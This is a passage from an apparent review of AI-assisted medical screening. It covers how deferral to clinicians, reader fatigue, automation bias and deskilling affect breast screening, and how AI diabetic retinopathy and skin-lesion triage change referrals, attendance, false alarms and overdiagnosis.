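The notice of deferral helped in one experiment and seems to have done harm in the other, perhaps because the tasks differed. The wildlife task had one question per photograph, so people told of a deferral had no answer from the AI. Jabbour's clinicians received a partial answer, with some conditions filled in and others blank. Deferral in breast screening looks more like the wildlife task, but a radiologist who already searches every mammogram carefully may be less able to concentrate harder than an online participant looking for zebras in photographs. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their pattern will hold for every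 task or level of expertise.

Both experiments suggest hiding the AI's answer on the cases it defers, as CoDoC does. Clinicians using CoDoC might also do better if a short notice told them the AI had deferred the case, but nobody has tested that on mammograms.

### Better performance after delegation

In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that AI delegation itself improved people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew about it. The researchers attribute this to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task.

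Pesenti and colleagues compared items that the AI had delegated with items drawn at random. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the AI delegating items that people find easy. That would support sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right, but it would not show that anyone reads a particular case better because an AI has passed it on. The finding that knowing about the delegation did no harm is more relevant to the simulations' assumption, and it conflicts with the clinicians' results in Jabbour's experiment.

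Who delegates to whom may also matter. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues report that people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI. In the Iranian mammography study, however, junior radiologists' results improved when the AI settled the cases they had marked as uncertain. People can delegate well only if they know which cases they are likely to get wrong, and radiologists who routinely grade their own suspicion may be better at recognizing them than most people.

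### A worklist with more disease in it

Deferral changes how common the disease is among the cases a clinician sees. In the chest X-ray test by Pesenti and colleagues, a collapsed lung was four or five times as common among the deferred images as in the whole set. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, so if the rate was the same in the test images, roughly one in seven deferred images would have shown one.

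PRAIM, the German screening study, shows a similar shift in practice. Radiologists found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations overall, but 14.2 per 1,000 among those the AI had not classed as normal.

Psychologists have described two ways such a shift could change a person's answers. The first is the prevalence effect, in which people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Evans and colleagues that found this effect in breast screening, where fewer than one mammogram in 100 shows cancer. Deferral should weaken the effect by making cancer more common in the worklist. Readers might then miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

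The other is the test-taker's effect, which comes from a mismatch between the answers people expect and the answers they give. A student who has chosen B five times in a row may start to doubt the sixth B, even if it is correct.

Pesenti and colleagues tested which effect deferral might cause by asking 226 people to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. A router had deferred on all the photographs. Each person received one of three mixtures and no feedback. The two approximate figures in the table are derived from the overall averages.

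| Smooth galaxies in the mixture | Correct on smooth | Correct on not smooth | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People in the lopsided groups did worse on whichever type was common. This fits the test-taker's effect better than the prevalence effect, which would have made them worse on the rare type. The participants probably expected something closer to an even split and labelled some galaxies of the common type as the rare type to balance their answers. In the lopsided groups, the longer a person had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Their accuracy did not change over the session, so fatigue or slow learning is an unlikely explanation.

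The participants were lay people with no prior knowledge of how common each type was. Screening radiologists know from experience that nearly all mammograms are normal, so a long run of normal images should not surprise them. But their expectations could be wrong for a new worklist of deferred cases. A radiologist who expects six cancers in 1,000 mammograms when there are 14 might dismiss some of them as improbable. One who has heard that the AI defers only difficult cases might expect far more than 14 and recall more healthy women as a result.

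As a remedy, Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases is unusual. MASAI's radiologists had a similar warning because they could see each examination's risk score, and their false alarms hardly increased.

### Readers who tire

Most routers treat the clinician as equally reliable from the first case of the day to the last. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, designed one that accounts for how many cases the clinician has already read. They cite a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual load.

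In their model, the reader's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one of their example curves, scaled to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, comes close to 100% after five cases, drops to 85% after about 38 and is below 75% by the 60th. They assume that only deferred cases tire the reader, and that the reader recovers fully before the next session.

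The router learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final decision and a penalty if the number of human readings falls outside a preset range. It can defer a hard case to a fresh reader, but later in the session it may let the AI decide an equally hard case because the reader is tired and has become less reliable than the AI.

In tests on four image collections, this router was more accurate than existing ones at every level of coverage the team tried. But the readers were simulated, and they tired along a curve the researchers had assumed. Their chance of a mistake depended on how many cases they had read, not on the image, so the tests leave out the possibility that deferred cases are harder for people as well as for the AI. Zhang and colleagues have shown that a router could use information about fatigue, but a hospital would first need to measure how its own readers tire.

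Their curve also suggests that deferral could make clinicians more accurate by giving them fewer cases to read. In AITIC, the Spanish trial, radiologists read only 36% of the images under the AI strategy. On the example curve, a reader's accuracy is 86% after 36 cases and 70% after all 100. A programme would lose this benefit if it filled the saved time with more deferred cases.

### Deferral with reasons for and against

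Another response to the difficulty of deferred cases is to help the clinician with them. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system around a language model that reads written reports of spinal scans. It estimates the probability that a report describes narrowing at a given place in the spine, and gives the best reason for and the best reason against.

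The system defers the cases where the estimated probability is closest to 50%:

*confidence = 2 × |probability − 0.5|*

A probability of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.8, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.2. The hospital sets the confidence level below which a person has to decide.

Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, tried the system on the 30 least certain of 540 test cases. Each person answered first, and only if they disagreed with the model did they see its reasons and get a chance to change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than either they or the model did alone. They changed their answers more often when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they were not simply accepting the model's answers.

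This seems to contradict the wildlife experiment, where the AI's answer made people less accurate on deferred cases. The order of steps may explain the difference, because Strong's participants had committed to an answer before they saw anything from the model. They also received arguments on both sides and had read about the model's past performance.

However, the study's design favoured guidance in two ways. Participants saw guidance only after they disagreed with the model, so it could never lead them away from an answer they shared with the model. The study also had no group that took a second look without guidance, and a second look alone might have corrected some mistakes. Specialists would have less to learn from the model's reasons than these participants did. Strong and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and its results justify a larger trial with clinicians more than use in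 a hospital.

### Images that the AI has called normal

If clinicians still read the cases on which the AI is confident, the opposite risk is that they read them too carelessly. Automation bias could lead a radiologist to glance at a mammogram tagged "normal" and miss a cancer. PRAIM has the best data on this from clinical practice, because its software classified every examination but showed the tags only to radiologists using the AI-supported viewer.

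Radiologists in the AI group took a median of 99 seconds to read examinations with an alert, and their median time for examinations tagged normal was about half that for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. On average, they spent 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on all others. These figures do not prove that radiologists neglected the examinations tagged normal, because Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, and an obviously normal mammogram takes less time to read with or without a tag.

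The cancer detection rates are more informative. Radiologists found cancer in these examinations little more than half as often in the AI group as in the control group. If the tag made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

The recall figures are evidence against neglect by radiologists. The table, calculated from the published counts, separates the examinations that the AI classed as normal from the rest. It excludes recalls and cancers that followed an accepted alert, to show how radiologists performed without that prompt.

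| Examinations | Recalls per 1,000, AI / control | Cancers per 1,000, AI / control |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as normal | 12.3 / 10.8 | 0.13 / 0.23 |
| Not classed as normal | 86.5 / 69.9 | 13.7 / 12.5 |

Radiologists recalled slightly more of the women whose images were tagged normal, although they should have recalled fewer if they had stopped looking properly at those images. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that a normal tag may reduce needless recalls through automation bias, but the raw counts show no such reduction. One reason may be that only one of the two readers used the AI viewer for most examinations. Another may be that radiologists who recalled many women tended to use the viewer more, which could hide a real effect of the tag.

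Even if the tag did cause radiologists to overlook cancers, the effect was small compared with the gain from AI. The shortfall relative to the control group's rate was about 16 cancers, or 0.06 per 1,000 women screened. The adjusted increase in detection was 1.0 per 1,000, after accounting for any such loss.

The bottom row of the table is the closest thing to a measurement of deferred reading in live screening. It covers mostly examinations on which the AI was not confident, and radiologists using the viewer could see that the normal tag was missing. They found about 10% more cancers than the control group, even without the alerts, and recalled 24% more women. Both increases would be expected if a missing tag made readers more suspicious, but differences between readers could explain some or all of them, since the gap in overall recall disappeared when Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for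 those differences. There is no sign that radiologists read these examinations worse.

### Skill that fades

The simulations also assume that clinicians will keep reading cases as well as they did when they read all of them. The main evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors find more of them. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

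A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, examined how doctors who were used to this help performed without it. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced the AI into routine use. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

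The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study was not randomised, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed between the two periods. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal and notes that it does not show a lasting loss. AI could also teach doctors what to look for. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) set up a prospective trial in Norway to study both effects in doctors with different levels of experience (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

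Strict deferral differs from the Polish situation because clinicians using a system such as CoDoC never see the AI's marks, so they cannot come to depend on them. They do, however, lose practice with ordinary images. A radiologist who reads a third as many mammograms, nearly all of them difficult, might lose the sense of what normal variation looks like and start to recall more healthy women. The same radiologist would see more cancers per hour, which could sharpen their judgement. Trainees have more to lose, because they would have to learn on hard cases without first reading thousands of easy ones. Programmes could preserve practice by adding some randomly chosen ordinary mammograms to every worklist.

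### An experiment that would settle the point

None of these experiments gave screening radiologists real deferred mammograms and compared the results with how the same radiologists read such mammograms in ordinary sessions. A screening programme could do this without leaving any image unread. The AI would score every examination and identify those it would defer, and the programme would randomly assign each of these to one of two worklists for the first reading. One worklist would mix the deferred examinations, unmarked, with all the others, as happens now. The other would contain only deferred examinations, and the radiologists would know this.

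A second radiologist would read every examination in the usual way. This would protect the women and reveal many of the cancers that the first reader missed, and two years of follow-up would reveal most of the rest. The study would compare the first readers' sensitivity and specificity on the two worklists. A third worklist could also show the AI's score, to test whether guidance helps.

Such a trial would have to be large. If first readers flag 75% of the cancers among deferred examinations in ordinary sessions, each group would need about 1,250 cancers for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. If 2% of deferred examinations show cancer and the AI defers 40% of all examinations, the trial would need to screen a little over 300,000 women, which is less than half the size of EDITH, the English trial. It would need more women if radiologists differed a lot in how they responded to deferral.

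Before the trial, the programme could use its own records to calculate how far its radiologists' reading accuracy could fall before deferral stopped helping, and use that as the non-inferiority margin. The trial should run for at least a year with the same radiologists, because a loss of skill would not appear in the first few sessions.

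## Eye and skin screening, where a deferred case becomes an appointment

Breast screening programmes already employ the radiologists who read deferred mammograms, and these radiologists can dismiss most false alarms without calling the woman back. In eye and skin services, the next person to assess a deferred case may be a specialist whom the patient has to travel to see. If nobody else looks at the image first, every case the AI can't decide becomes a referral.

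### Photographs that nobody can grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Screening staff photograph each retina, and a human or an AI grades the disease in the photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the stage in which fragile new vessels grow. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies, five of which counted moderate disease or worse as referable, meaning serious enough for an eye specialist to examine.

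A programme also needs a rule for photographs that are too dark or blurred to grade. It can't clear patients on the basis of these photographs, because they may have disease that isn't visible. Many programmes refer all of these patients.

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes attend eye screening and 100 of them have referable disease. The AI can't grade the photographs of 100 people, and disease is as common among them as in the whole group, so 10 of them have it. If the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on the other 900 people, it flags 81 of the 90 with disease and 81 of the 810 without.

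The programme could refer everyone with an ungradable photograph, or send those photographs to a remote human grader first. In this example, the grader can read 60 of the 100 photographs and grades them correctly, and the programme refers the other 40 people.

| Rule for ungradable photographs | Referrals | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone | 262 | 91 | 171 |
| Remote grader first | 208 | 91 | 117 |

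The grader spares 54 people an appointment without missing any disease. The grader could also check the AI's 162 flags and remove some of the 81 false alarms, but might dismiss a few correct flags.

Human graders can't read some photographs either. *Effectiveness of Teleretinal Imaging–Based Hospital Referral Compared With Universal Referral* reports a trial of remote grading in which 43 patients (10.8%) were referred to hospital because their photographs were ungradable, mostly due to narrow pupils. That was about twice as many as the 20 patients referred for moderate or worse disease or swelling at the centre of the retina.

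### From nurses' cameras to hospitals in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Most of the patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, which Fudzilla reported could take up to ten weeks.

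Google tried to shorten this wait with an AI that graded photographs in the clinic. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the work at 11 clinics and interviewed the nurses. The AI rejected about a fifth of the photographs as ungradable, partly because few clinics had a room dark enough to take good photographs. The original protocol required those patients to see a specialist, although nurses thought they could read some of the rejected photographs themselves.

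Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt comfortable judging whether disease was present, but their ability varied, so they could not simply have replaced the specialists. The team instead changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral, which amounts to adding the remote grader from the worked example. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the change as a way to avoid needless travel, missed work and worry.

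A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the AI's accuracy on 7,651 patients screened in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI gave a result on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the AI had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The specialists had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

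Even so, 2,412 of the patients (31.5%) received a referral. The reasons included poor eyesight and ungradable photographs as well as retinopathy, so the AI's accuracy on readable photographs is a poor guide to how many people had to travel. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary, noted that the study also did not establish whether patients were more likely to follow a referral they received on the spot.

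### The first device to work without a clinician

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without human oversight. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the evidence behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 primary care patients who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images than the AI had. The AI's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the trial's preset targets.

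Nearly 24% of the participants had disease that the device should flag. At that rate, about three in four people flagged would have the disease. If only 10% of patients had it, about half of the people flagged would not have it, even with the same accuracy.

The device could grade the images of 96.1% of participants after its operators had standardised training. Leigh and colleagues collected later results from routine care, and these were often much worse.

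| Study | AI product | Setting | Ungradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial | IDx-DR | US primary care, adults | 3.9% |
| ACCESS trial, 2024 | IDx-DR | US clinic for young people with diabetes | 0% |
| Dow and colleagues, 2023 | IDx-DR | US, before-and-after study | 35.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | EyeArt | US primary care, adults | 29.4% |
| Chotcomwongse and colleagues, 2025 | Google's ARDA | Thailand | 58.3% |

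The first three rows cover the same product, so differences in patients, cameras and technique probably matter more than the software. Neither Dow nor Liu used drops to widen patients' pupils, and the Thai team began using them partway through its study. Young people tend to have wide pupils and clear lenses, which may explain why ACCESS had no ungradable results.

The device in the pivotal trial now has a competitor, AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Most of the team work for its manufacturer. These studies again enrolled people with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. To estimate how many patients it would send to hospital, a programme should run a trial period with its own cameras and staff, because the ungradable rate can matter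 as much as the specificity.

### Do patients go to the appointment?

A referral helps only if the patient goes to the appointment. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) followed 64 people referred by an AI-based programme. Only nine of them (14%) saw an eye doctor. Researchers reached 28 of the 64, and the most common reason given for not going was the harvest.

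AI can produce a result while the patient is still in the clinic, which might make the patient more likely to attend a referral appointment. The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested this. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the AI graded 827 people and flagged 275 for referral. The researchers randomly assigned those 275 to hear either at once, with a colour-coded report, or three to five days later by text message and phone, after a human had graded their photographs. In the first group 51.5% kept the appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second.

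Both groups had the same AI grading, so the 12-point difference measures the effect of giving patients a faster result, not a better one. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the data are also compatible with almost no effect. A human grader who gave the result while the patient waited might achieve the same effect.

The ACCESS trial found a larger difference, but it compared only the flagged patients in the AI group with everyone in the control group. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that 16 of the 25 young people whom the AI flagged (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. In the control group, staff told all 83 participants to have a routine eye examination, and 18 (22%) did. A person who has just heard that their eyes may be damaged has a stronger reason to go than one who is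 due for a check. The AI's specificity was 78.9% by a retina specialist's estimate, so it would flag about one in five people without disease.

Across all six studies, Leigh and colleagues found that patients in AI-assisted programmes were 1.89 times as likely to attend (interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The studies varied widely, and some also gave the AI group phone calls or reminders. In the 2025 Thai study, which alternated weekly between AI and nurses' grading, 89.1% attended after AI screening. The review gives attendance after nurses' grading as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another, and says that if 77.3% is used, the difference could be due to chance.

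The table applies these attendance rates to the earlier example of 1,000 patients. It uses 22% for a general instruction to see a specialist, 51.5% for an immediate referral and 39.6% for a delayed one. The rates come from different countries, so the table is only an illustration.

| Who is told to attend | Referrals | Visits | Visitors with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with diabetes | 1,000 | 220 | 22 |
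| AI flags and all ungradable photographs | 262 | 135 | 47 |
| AI flags, with a remote grader for ungradable photographs | 208 | 102 | 46 |

If a service currently refers everyone with diabetes, even an AI with many false alarms and ungradable photographs would reduce needless visits and probably find more disease. The choice between the last two rows is closer. The remote grader prevents 33 visits, but because of the delay, about one person with disease who would have gone stays away. A grader who could answer within minutes would avoid this loss, though a country with few specialists may struggle to provide one.

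A larger trial should give a firmer answer. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a plan to randomise 2,364 people to an immediate AI result with counselling or to the usual wait of two to four weeks. The trial will measure attendance among people who truly have referable disease, which avoids the unequal comparison in ACCESS.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

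AI triage of skin lesions differs from screening in that the patients already have a mole or other mark that worried a general practitioner (GP). England's National Health Service (NHS) has a special pathway for these urgent referrals. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only about 6% of them turn out to be skin cancer.

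The main AI product is DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM assigns it to one of several types. If the lesion could be more than one type, DERM chooses the most serious. When DERM works autonomously, it performs gatekeeper triage. Patients whose lesions it labels benign leave the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for, and the others go on to a dermatologist.

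*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) estimates the results of using DERM autonomously, based on lesions it had assessed at two NHS centres, mostly in 2022 and 2023. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers per 1,000 patients.

| Result of autonomous DERM | Patients |
|---|---|
| Discharged, with no need for a referral | 515 |
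| Discharged, but needed a referral | 8 |
| Referred, and needed it | 171 |
| Referred needlessly | 306 |

About 48% of patients would still need a dermatologist, and nearly two thirds of them would have a benign lesion. Most of the eight people wrongly discharged would have basal cell carcinoma, a slow-growing cancer that rarely spreads. Two or three would have a melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, which are more dangerous. These are estimates, because the centres did not biopsy most of the lesions that dermatologists judged harmless.

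The table covers only lesions that DERM can assess. NICE reports that about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, for example because they are under hair, on a nail or on the sole of the foot. If dermatologists saw all of these, DERM would discharge about 39% of patients on the pathway rather than 52%.

### How many appointments triage saves

Results from individual hospitals depend on who receives the cases that DERM does not discharge. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI* reports that at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, DERM discharged 36% of patients by itself and the hospital's dermatologists discharged another 18%. Before the hospital had AI, its dermatologists discharged 37% by reviewing photographs remotely. Most of the reduction in appointments therefore came from having someone review a photograph before booking one. DERM's clearest contribution was to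 take over much of that review.

A hospital in Salford, in north-west England, used DERM differently. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, studied the first 1,230 lesions DERM assessed there, starting in November 2024. For 711 of them, the patient went straight to a face-to-face appointment without a dermatologist reviewing the photographs. Dermatologists remotely reviewed the other 519, including every lesion DERM would have discharged. Only 274 patients (22.3%) avoided an appointment.

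Of the 711 lesions that went straight to clinic, dermatologists biopsied 318. Some patients with the other 393 lesions needed treatment or another check, but a remote reviewer could probably have discharged many of them. At Chelsea and Westminster, dermatologists discharged about 28% of the patients DERM had passed to them. At that rate, a remote review in Salford would have avoided about 200 more appointments and raised the share discharged from 22% to about 39%.

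In the Salford study, the AI system DERM could not analyse 208 of the photographs. The published counts imply that remote reviewers discharged 43 of those patients, or about one in five. The rest still needed an appointment, so remote review only partly solves the problem of ungradable images.

### Cancers among the lesions DERM would discharge

In Salford, human review found one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas among the lesions that DERM had called benign. Dermatologists reviewed 311 lesions that DERM had diagnosed, so these four cancers were about one in every 78 lesions. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to remove the human check.

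The check also keeps people without cancer on the pathway. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* covers four NHS sites where dermatologists gave a second read to lesions that DERM considered low risk. They overturned 754 potential discharges (36%), and seven of those patients had cancer. That is about 107 people without cancer for each cancer found. The figure for mammograms that PRAIM's AI tagged normal was similar, at about 94.

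Other dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754 patients, so the second readers had often been more cautious than the lesions warranted. The evaluation found no sign that second readers had discharged anyone wrongly, but it looked only for patients who returned within six months, and some missed cancers may take longer to reappear. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, an earlier study of two hospitals, also found no case in which a lesion discharged by DERM's pathway later came back as cancer.

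The manufacturer usually reports safety as negative predictive value, the share of patients with a benign result who do not have cancer. McLauchlan and colleagues report a value of 99.5% for all skin cancers in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, which means one missed cancer in every 200 discharges. Walton and colleagues' estimates imply about one wrong discharge in 65. The software versions and definitions differ, and the measure also depends on how common cancer is among the patients. If 6% of patients had cancer, calling every lesion benign would give a negative predictive value of 94%.

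DERM's benefit also depends on what it replaces. NICE cites one study in which DERM's specificity was 73.3%, similar to the 71.9% for dermatologists reading photographs. In another, DERM's specificity was 45.0%, compared with 77.4% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. Sensitivity was similar in both comparisons. AI would save more face-to-face appointments in areas where GPs can only refer patients to be seen in person than in areas that already review photographs well.

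Earnshaw and colleagues are also concerned that when a case reaches a clinic, a dermatologist who sees a wrong diagnosis from DERM may follow it. Among the 318 biopsied lesions, DERM had named the exact diagnosis in 28.6% and dermatologists in 61.6%. The researchers suggest hiding DERM's exact diagnosis and showing only whether the lesion is likely to be malignant, premalignant or benign, which DERM judges well.

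### Conditions for discharge without a dermatologist

In May 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while researchers collect more evidence. Hospitals must monitor its accuracy, and a health professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. Skin cancer is much rarer in these groups, so researchers have few cases to test the software on. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* also says that patients must give informed consent, and advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and removing it once they are confident in how the service works. NICE reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

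NICE's committee was unsure whether DERM would free as much of dermatologists' time as its discharge rate suggests. Someone with psoriasis may leave the urgent pathway but still need a routine appointment. Patients who don't trust an AI result may also go back to their GP.

The use of autonomous DERM is growing before that evidence is available. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, which has 9 million people, are introducing it from autumn 2026. Skin Analytics expects it to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment. That is lower than Walton and colleagues' 52%, but plausible once ineligible lesions are counted.

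### What carries over from breast screening

Local conditions affect AI eye screening much as they affect breast screening. Google's breast system flagged far more women than planned when London's equipment changed, and IDx-DR went from 4% ungradable results in its pivotal trial to 35% in one routine service. In both cases, a trial on well-prepared images poorly predicted how many people would need further attention. Rechecking the AI's confident negatives also seems to find similarly few missed cases in breast and skin services, although skin patients start with a lesion that a GP found suspicious.

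The low recall rates in breast screening carry over to eye and skin screening only if someone can dismiss an AI flag without seeing the patient. If each of the AI's extra flags in GEMINI had led directly to an appointment, 12% of the women in the study would have made an extra trip to hospital, instead of 0.5%. Dermatologists at Chelsea and Westminster can discharge patients from photographs, but a rural eye clinic that refers every flag and every ungradable photograph has no such step.

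A clinician can review a flagged case remotely if the image is usable and comes with enough information to judge it. Breast radiologists can often dismiss a flag by checking earlier mammograms. A dermatologist seeing a mole for the first time may have no earlier photograph, and a retinal specialist can't assess a retina hidden by a cataract. Remote review will therefore remove a smaller share of false alarms in some eye and skin services than in breast screening.

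Finding the extra cancers in MASAI and PRAIM depended on radiologists and AI reading the same images. Clinics without an eye specialist can't pair AI with a specialist in this way, so they will probably benefit most from using AI to screen people who would otherwise have waited weeks for a result or never been examined.

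## What the extra referrals cost and what they gain

At AITIC's rates, screening 10,000 women with AI would lead to 70 more recalls and find 10 more cancers, so 60 more healthy women would have tests they did not need. Whether this is over-referral depends on how much a needless recall harms a woman, how many of the 10 extra cancers would ever have caused problems, and what else the health service could have done with the money and staff.

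### What a needless recall leads to

Most unnecessary recalls involve only more imaging. In PRAIM, the German study, about 12% of recalled women without cancer had a biopsy. At that rate, about seven of the 60 would have a biopsy.

In PRAIM, AI did not make biopsies with a harmless result more common. After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found slightly more biopsies with AI (10.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 9.6), but a larger share of them confirmed cancer (64.5%, compared with 59.2%). That works out to about 3.7 biopsies with a harmless result per 1,000 women screened with AI, and 3.9 per 1,000 screened without it.

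Tests can also end without a clear answer. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026), radiologists at an American hospital rated 106 of 474 follow-up examinations "probably benign", which usually means repeat imaging some months later. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.4% of such findings prove to be cancer within two years.

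Wang and colleagues cite long-term studies in which false positives led to lasting anxiety and a lower quality of life. Serious physical harm is less common. Needle biopsies are generally safe, but 4–6% of open surgical biopsies cause an infection. The chance of a false positive builds up with repeated screening, and about 38% of American women who have a digital mammogram every two years get at least one within ten years. The share should be lower in most of Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women than the 10–12% recalled at each screen in America.

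A false alarm may keep some women away from later screening. In an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screens, which Wang and colleagues review, 77% of women returned after a normal result. That fell to 67% after a false positive that led to a biopsy recommendation, 61% after one that required early repeat imaging, and 56% after two false positives in a row. Another study found a relative fall of only 3%.

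These figures suggest that between one and ten of the 60 women would skip their next screen because of the recall. Screening finds about seven cancers per 1,000 women, so even if ten stayed away, the chance that one of them missed a cancer diagnosis in that round would be only about 7%. Lost attendance is therefore a small part of the harm, and most of it comes from the worry, the time and the tests.

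### Early treatment or overdiagnosis

A recall can lead to earlier treatment for a woman who has cancer. Among women aged 55 to 74, 0.5% of cancers found at screening had already spread to distant organs, compared with 6.5% of interval cancers, according to registry figures in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025).

That comparison overstates the benefit of screening. Slow-growing cancers spend longer in the breast before they cause symptoms, so screening is more likely to catch them, and the slowest would never have caused symptoms. Wang and colleagues report that published estimates of overdiagnosis range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method.

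The table lists ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) separately from the invasive cancers that PRAIM's radiologists found. Grade describes how abnormal the cells of an invasive cancer look, and grade 3 cancers tend to grow fastest.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Relative change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +68% (30% to 117%) |
| All invasive | 5.2 | 4.8 | +8% (−4% to 21%) |
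| Invasive, grade 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | +30% (1% to 68%) |
| Invasive, grade 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | +10% (−6% to 28%) |
| Invasive, grade 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −29% (−48% to −1%) |

DCIS accounts for more than half of the total increase. The rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance, and it came from the lower grades. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but so would earlier detection, because some untreated DCIS becomes invasive. Eisemann and colleagues think some of the extra cases would otherwise have turned up later as invasive cancers.

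The fall in grade 3 cancers is harder to explain. Finding more cancers early at a screen can't reduce the number of fast-growing tumours women already have when they arrive for it. Radiologists using AI may have missed some, or the two groups of women may have differed. The fall may also be due to chance, since the interval only just excludes no change and the researchers compared many subgroups.

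In MASAI, the Swedish trial, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But an invasive cancer that would never have caused harm would probably also be small and confined to the breast, so these features can't distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis.

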